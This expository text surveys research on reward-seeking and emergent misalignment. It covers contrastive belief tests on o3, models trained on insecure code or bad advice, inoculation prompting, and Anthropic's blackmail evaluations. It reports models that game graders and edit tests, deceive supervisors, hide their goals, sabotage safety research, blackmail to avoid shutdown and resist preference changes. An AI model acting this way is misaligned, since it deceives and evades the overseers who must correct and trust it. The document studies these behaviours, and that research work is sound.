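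Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results directly into its code, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model has behaved as its developers hoped, so anyone judging it by its behaviour alone would count this as a success. This model closely resembles the human simulator in the vault example.

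To tell the two motives apart, researchers need a case in which the grader and the developers want different things. Simply describing such a case in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognize it as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore changes what the model believes by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader likes a certain programming style and the company's leadership likes the opposite. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

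grader gap = how often the model uses style F when the grader wants F and the leadership does not − how often it uses F when the leadership wants F and the grader does not

A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points. The opposing preference is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an earlier version of the test, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style.

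Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. It was less reliable for the copy trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three other kinds of task. The method also gave sensible results for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for passing tests and that had learned to pass them by editing them. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

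The researchers then applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool that it then needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

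| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Developers who saw only the right-hand column would think training had made the model more honest, since it broke its promise 9% of the time instead of 24%. The middle column shows that the late version is honest mostly when it believes honesty is to its advantage. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

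This is good evidence about one training run, but other runs may differ. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main kinds of programming task. Most of the tasks were also short and simple. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed behaviour, and they warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work.

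### Why more varied training may not help

When a model learns the wrong rule, developers usually add training cases in which the right and wrong rules disagree. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Moving the coin exposes this mistake, because an AI that only runs to the right will stop getting rewards. But a reward-seeking AI would go wherever the grader gives the reward, so it would score as well as an AI that wanted what the developers wanted, no matter where they put the coin.

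More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 training episodes. If they spread these evenly over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one environment gets practice in 100 episodes, while the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it" can get practice in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training makes it dominant by the end. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means that the variety needed follows a power law:

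variety needed ≈ C / pᵏ

Here p is the initial probability of reward-seeking, and C and k are positive constants. If k were 1, making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start would only multiply the variety needed to bring it out by ten.

Training can make a motive more common even if the grader doesn't reward the motive itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to occur in high-quality actions and less common when it tended to occur in poor ones. The paper models this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose main term is the covariance between a trait and success. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, so which traits spread depends partly on how a model reasons before reinforcement learning begins.

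Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The o3 results do not test it directly, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied training.

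The hypothesis also depends on grader errors to favour reward-seeking over good motives. Doing what the developers intend is a general strategy too, and it earns full marks wherever the grader rewards what they intend. Reward-seeking does better where the grader is wrong, just as the human simulator gains from every mislabelled case. More varied training will usually introduce more of these errors unless the graders also improve. Wider coverage can therefore strengthen the wrong core while making the AI's record on checked cases look better.

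### Knowing what is wanted and not doing it

Even a truthful report of what an AI knows would not be enough if the AI did not act on that knowledge. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out as an example, the late version of o3 recalls that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasons that the grader runs tests, which will fail if it stops and admits that it cannot finish. It describes its plan as "explicit deception", makes the promise to the supervisor and breaks it. The model correctly understood what its developers wanted but did not act on that understanding.

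## Do good and bad behaviour move together in language models?

In the example with thirteen features, an AI could have the wrong 13th weight because nothing connected it to the other twelve. If something in a language model connects its values, its behaviour in checked cases is better evidence about unchecked ones. Much of the evidence for such a connection comes from models that began behaving badly. In emergent misalignment, a language model that is fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in a broad range of situations. Jan Betley and colleagues found this by accident. As Betley recounts in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post collecting early reactions, they had trained models to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own habits. The models' outputs described them as poorly aligned with human values,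 so the researchers checked whether this was true.

### Training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, first released in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

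The researchers also varied the training data to find out what caused the effect.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Broadly misaligned |
| Secure code for similar requests | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for example to teach a class | Normal |
| Compliance with openly harmful requests | No comparable broad misalignment |
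| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

In the teaching version, the model's answers were the same as in the original experiment and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the model responds to the intent the code implies, since a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but would not secretly add it to someone's project. The effect also appeared in a model that had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply reverses a list of prohibitions from earlier safety training.

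Owain Evans, who supervised the project, gave a fuller explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Evans said that a chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and that training on insecure code changes the model's picture of that character. He argued that a generally malicious character fits this training better because human writing contains many such people, but very few who sabotage Python code and are scrupulous about everything else. In another of his team's experiments, a model was trained on 90 harmless answers about things like favourite music and soup, which together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data had left politics out. The core in this case is a familiar character. The model had already learned from human text which traits go together, so a few examples were enough to identify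 the character and settle the model's behaviour on many other questions.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on insecure code was the first open model to show the effect clearly. But only 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 69% were coherent, so it was hard to tell bad values from general damage. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared in all nine models they tested, which ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. It also extended beyond the training topic, as 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on extreme sports were not about sport.

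In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the same group (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to a normal model's activity made it misbehave, and removing it from a misaligned model restored good behaviour. The direction also worked on models trained on different data. Directions from different models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

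The researchers could also produce a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved well otherwise, but they had to penalise it directly for changing its behaviour elsewhere, because mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. Learning to behave badly in general reduced errors on the training data more than learning only to give bad medical advice, for the same amount of change to the model's weights. The general change was also more stable, in that small disturbances to it harmed performance on the training data less.

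A variation on the thirteen-feature example, again only an illustration, shows how this can happen. Let each weight depend partly on a setting g that all the features share and partly on a setting d of its own:

wᵢ = 3g + dᵢ

Every weight starts at 1, and training has to move w₁ to −1. The size of a change is the sum of the squares of the changes to the settings. Changing only d₁ would require lowering it by 2, a change of size 4. The smallest change that works lowers g by 0.6 and d₁ by 0.2, with a size of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. But lowering g by 0.6 takes 1.8 off every weight, so the other twelve fall from 1 to −0.8 even though no training example involved them.

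The same arithmetic works in the other direction, so good training on one feature could repair the others, but only those that depend on the shared setting g.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some further support for the claim that the broad change is hard to avoid. They varied the learning schedule, looking for a run that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. However, Soligo and colleagues warn that they have not tested whether their measures of efficiency and stability can predict how a new model will generalize.

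### How far the effect reaches

One reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that misalignment spreads only weakly between domains. On questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, against 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The 20% figure came from a different set of questions that the researchers had selected. The reader argued that the follow-up found much higher rates because it trained models on bad advice and then tested them on questions that mostly invite advice, so the training and the test were more alike. Turner and colleagues replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from recommending the murder of a husband, even if both are advice. They thought the dispute was partly about what counts as a domain.

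Later measurements support much of this objection. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil always fell with distance. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

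They also found that the shared direction is less general than it had seemed. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. In terms of the illustration, there seem to be several shared settings, each covering a cluster of related prompts, so a good record on one cluster may be little evidence of good behaviour on another.

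In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 training sets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways. The models still misbehaved in a stricter test that left out questions on the training topic. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost none of this misbehaviour.

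Such results can easily mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to make misaligned models behave well almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### From cheating to sabotage

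Training on insecure code without a warning is artificial, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. As Evans described the results to Qureshi, learning to cheat led the model to misbehave in other ways. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to maximise reward, then answered that it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers had it work on a real safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

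Telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread. The model can then cheat without its behaviour implying a dishonest character, much as in the teaching version of the insecure-code experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in training its production models, and tests whether it and two other remedies remove the problem or hide it.

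The other two remedies were to mix bad training data with good data and to train on good data afterwards. All three worked on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues then changed the questions to resemble the bad training data. One model was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

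| Training of GPT-4.1 | Standard questions | Questions that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | At most about 2% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Almost none | 7.1% misaligned |

The second row revises one of the original controls. The teaching version had seemed to prevent the effect, but in GPT-4.1 it had partly hidden the effect. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. Inoculation prompts could also become triggers. Some models trained under the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing later called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to do so. These effects were weaker, but did not disappear, when models trained on their own outputs or on written reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's method.

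The 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean checks would not cover such prompts, because nobody would think to include a fishing trip.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has tried to use the connections between behaviours to spread good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from tests in which a model working on its own has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the best-known test, the model learns from a company's emails that it faces shutdown and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

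The researchers tried the obvious remedy on Claude Sonnet 4, which was to train it on many similar scenarios in which the model behaves well. They averaged the results of three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
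| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Ethical reasoning, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to correlated coverage. In that training data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the tests. They still worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character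 and values it wants Claude to have.

In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories concerned blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result was less encouraging, as documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in realistic tests.

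Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have seen little difference between the models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version of the report, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test.

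The perfect score comes from tests of particular scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out others in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They also do not fully understand why their methods work and don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

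### Good news or bad news?

Yudkowsky had not predicted emergent misalignment. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, then the model seems to have one central distinction between good and bad, with its good traits linked to one another. People could then influence all of those traits by working on some of them. He thought this might let them get more useful work out of AIs, perhaps in biotechnology, before the AIs become dangerous.

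He did not expect it to last. He compared current models to someone who has memorized a million routes through a town, and a superintelligence to someone with a map. The superintelligence would keep its knowledge of the world, its planning and its preferences separate, so a change to one need not affect the others. He also pointed out that the misaligned models could still speak English, which suggests that their basic abilities were never closely tied to their good behaviour.

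Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, raise two further doubts in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they argue that the direction inside the model may only correlate with goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. A superintelligence that pushed hard in that direction would then reach a bad result, as the AI in the smile example did. They also question whether the concept of goodness drives the model at all. A model whose output favours virtue after one light adjustment and vice after another may have both concepts, while something else determines which one guides its behaviour. The late version of o3 is an example, because it had information about what its leaders wanted but did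 otherwise.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind (not the Turner of the follow-up study) thought the result was bad news. He already believed that good training generalizes well, because developers had found it fairly easy to make models that are both helpful and harmless. He learned from the result that training can also generalize in a harmful direction nobody expected. He added that if a model's final values depend heavily on what it absorbed from its original training text, correcting them by trial and error will take more effort.

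The two readings are compatible, because when behaviours are strongly connected, both good and bad training affect more of them. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect narrow ethical training to improve a misaligned model more broadly. But he pointed out that developers need behaviour much more specific than general goodness, that they need it very reliably, and that almost any departure from it is bad. If a chatbot has a billion users, seriously misaligned behaviour towards one in a thousand of them affects a million people.

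### The case of Claude 3 Opus

Some researchers think a well-behaved model is better evidence than a misbehaving one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned and names Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, as his favourite. He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer what Claude 3 Opus or a typical human would want after ideal reflection. One critic replied that the comparison must be about what Claude would want with no humans around. A rock with "ask Evan" written on it would also lead people to acceptable answers about ethics, without showing that alignment is easy.

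Another participant in the debate cited Claude 3 Opus as evidence against a claim close to the one in *AGI Ruin*, that good values take much longer to describe than abilities. If that were true of values, training on limited examples should have produced good conduct in those cases and odd conduct elsewhere. Instead, Claude 3 Opus acts as if it cares about people in a wide range of situations, including some far from its training, and sometimes in ways its developers did not intend.

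The critic replied that people were still overseeing the model, and that AIs do learn to game their training where oversight is weaker. He said the hard problems concern AIs that pursue goals over long periods, have preferences about their successors and do work that people cannot judge, none of which has been tested with Claude 3 Opus. The first participant agreed that those problems remain, and put the strength of the evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds. The critic then accepted that the evidence counted more strongly against some views from 2022 than he had acknowledged.

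A more hopeful reply to Hubinger's essay treats Claude 3 Opus as the first in a chain of aligned models, each of which helps to align a slightly smarter one. This works only if each model passes on what people want with little loss, and OpenAI's experiment with weak teachers was discouraging on that point. Claude 3 Opus also has a weakness as the first model. It resisted changes to its preferences in the 2024 experiment, so its broad good conduct did not include corrigibility.
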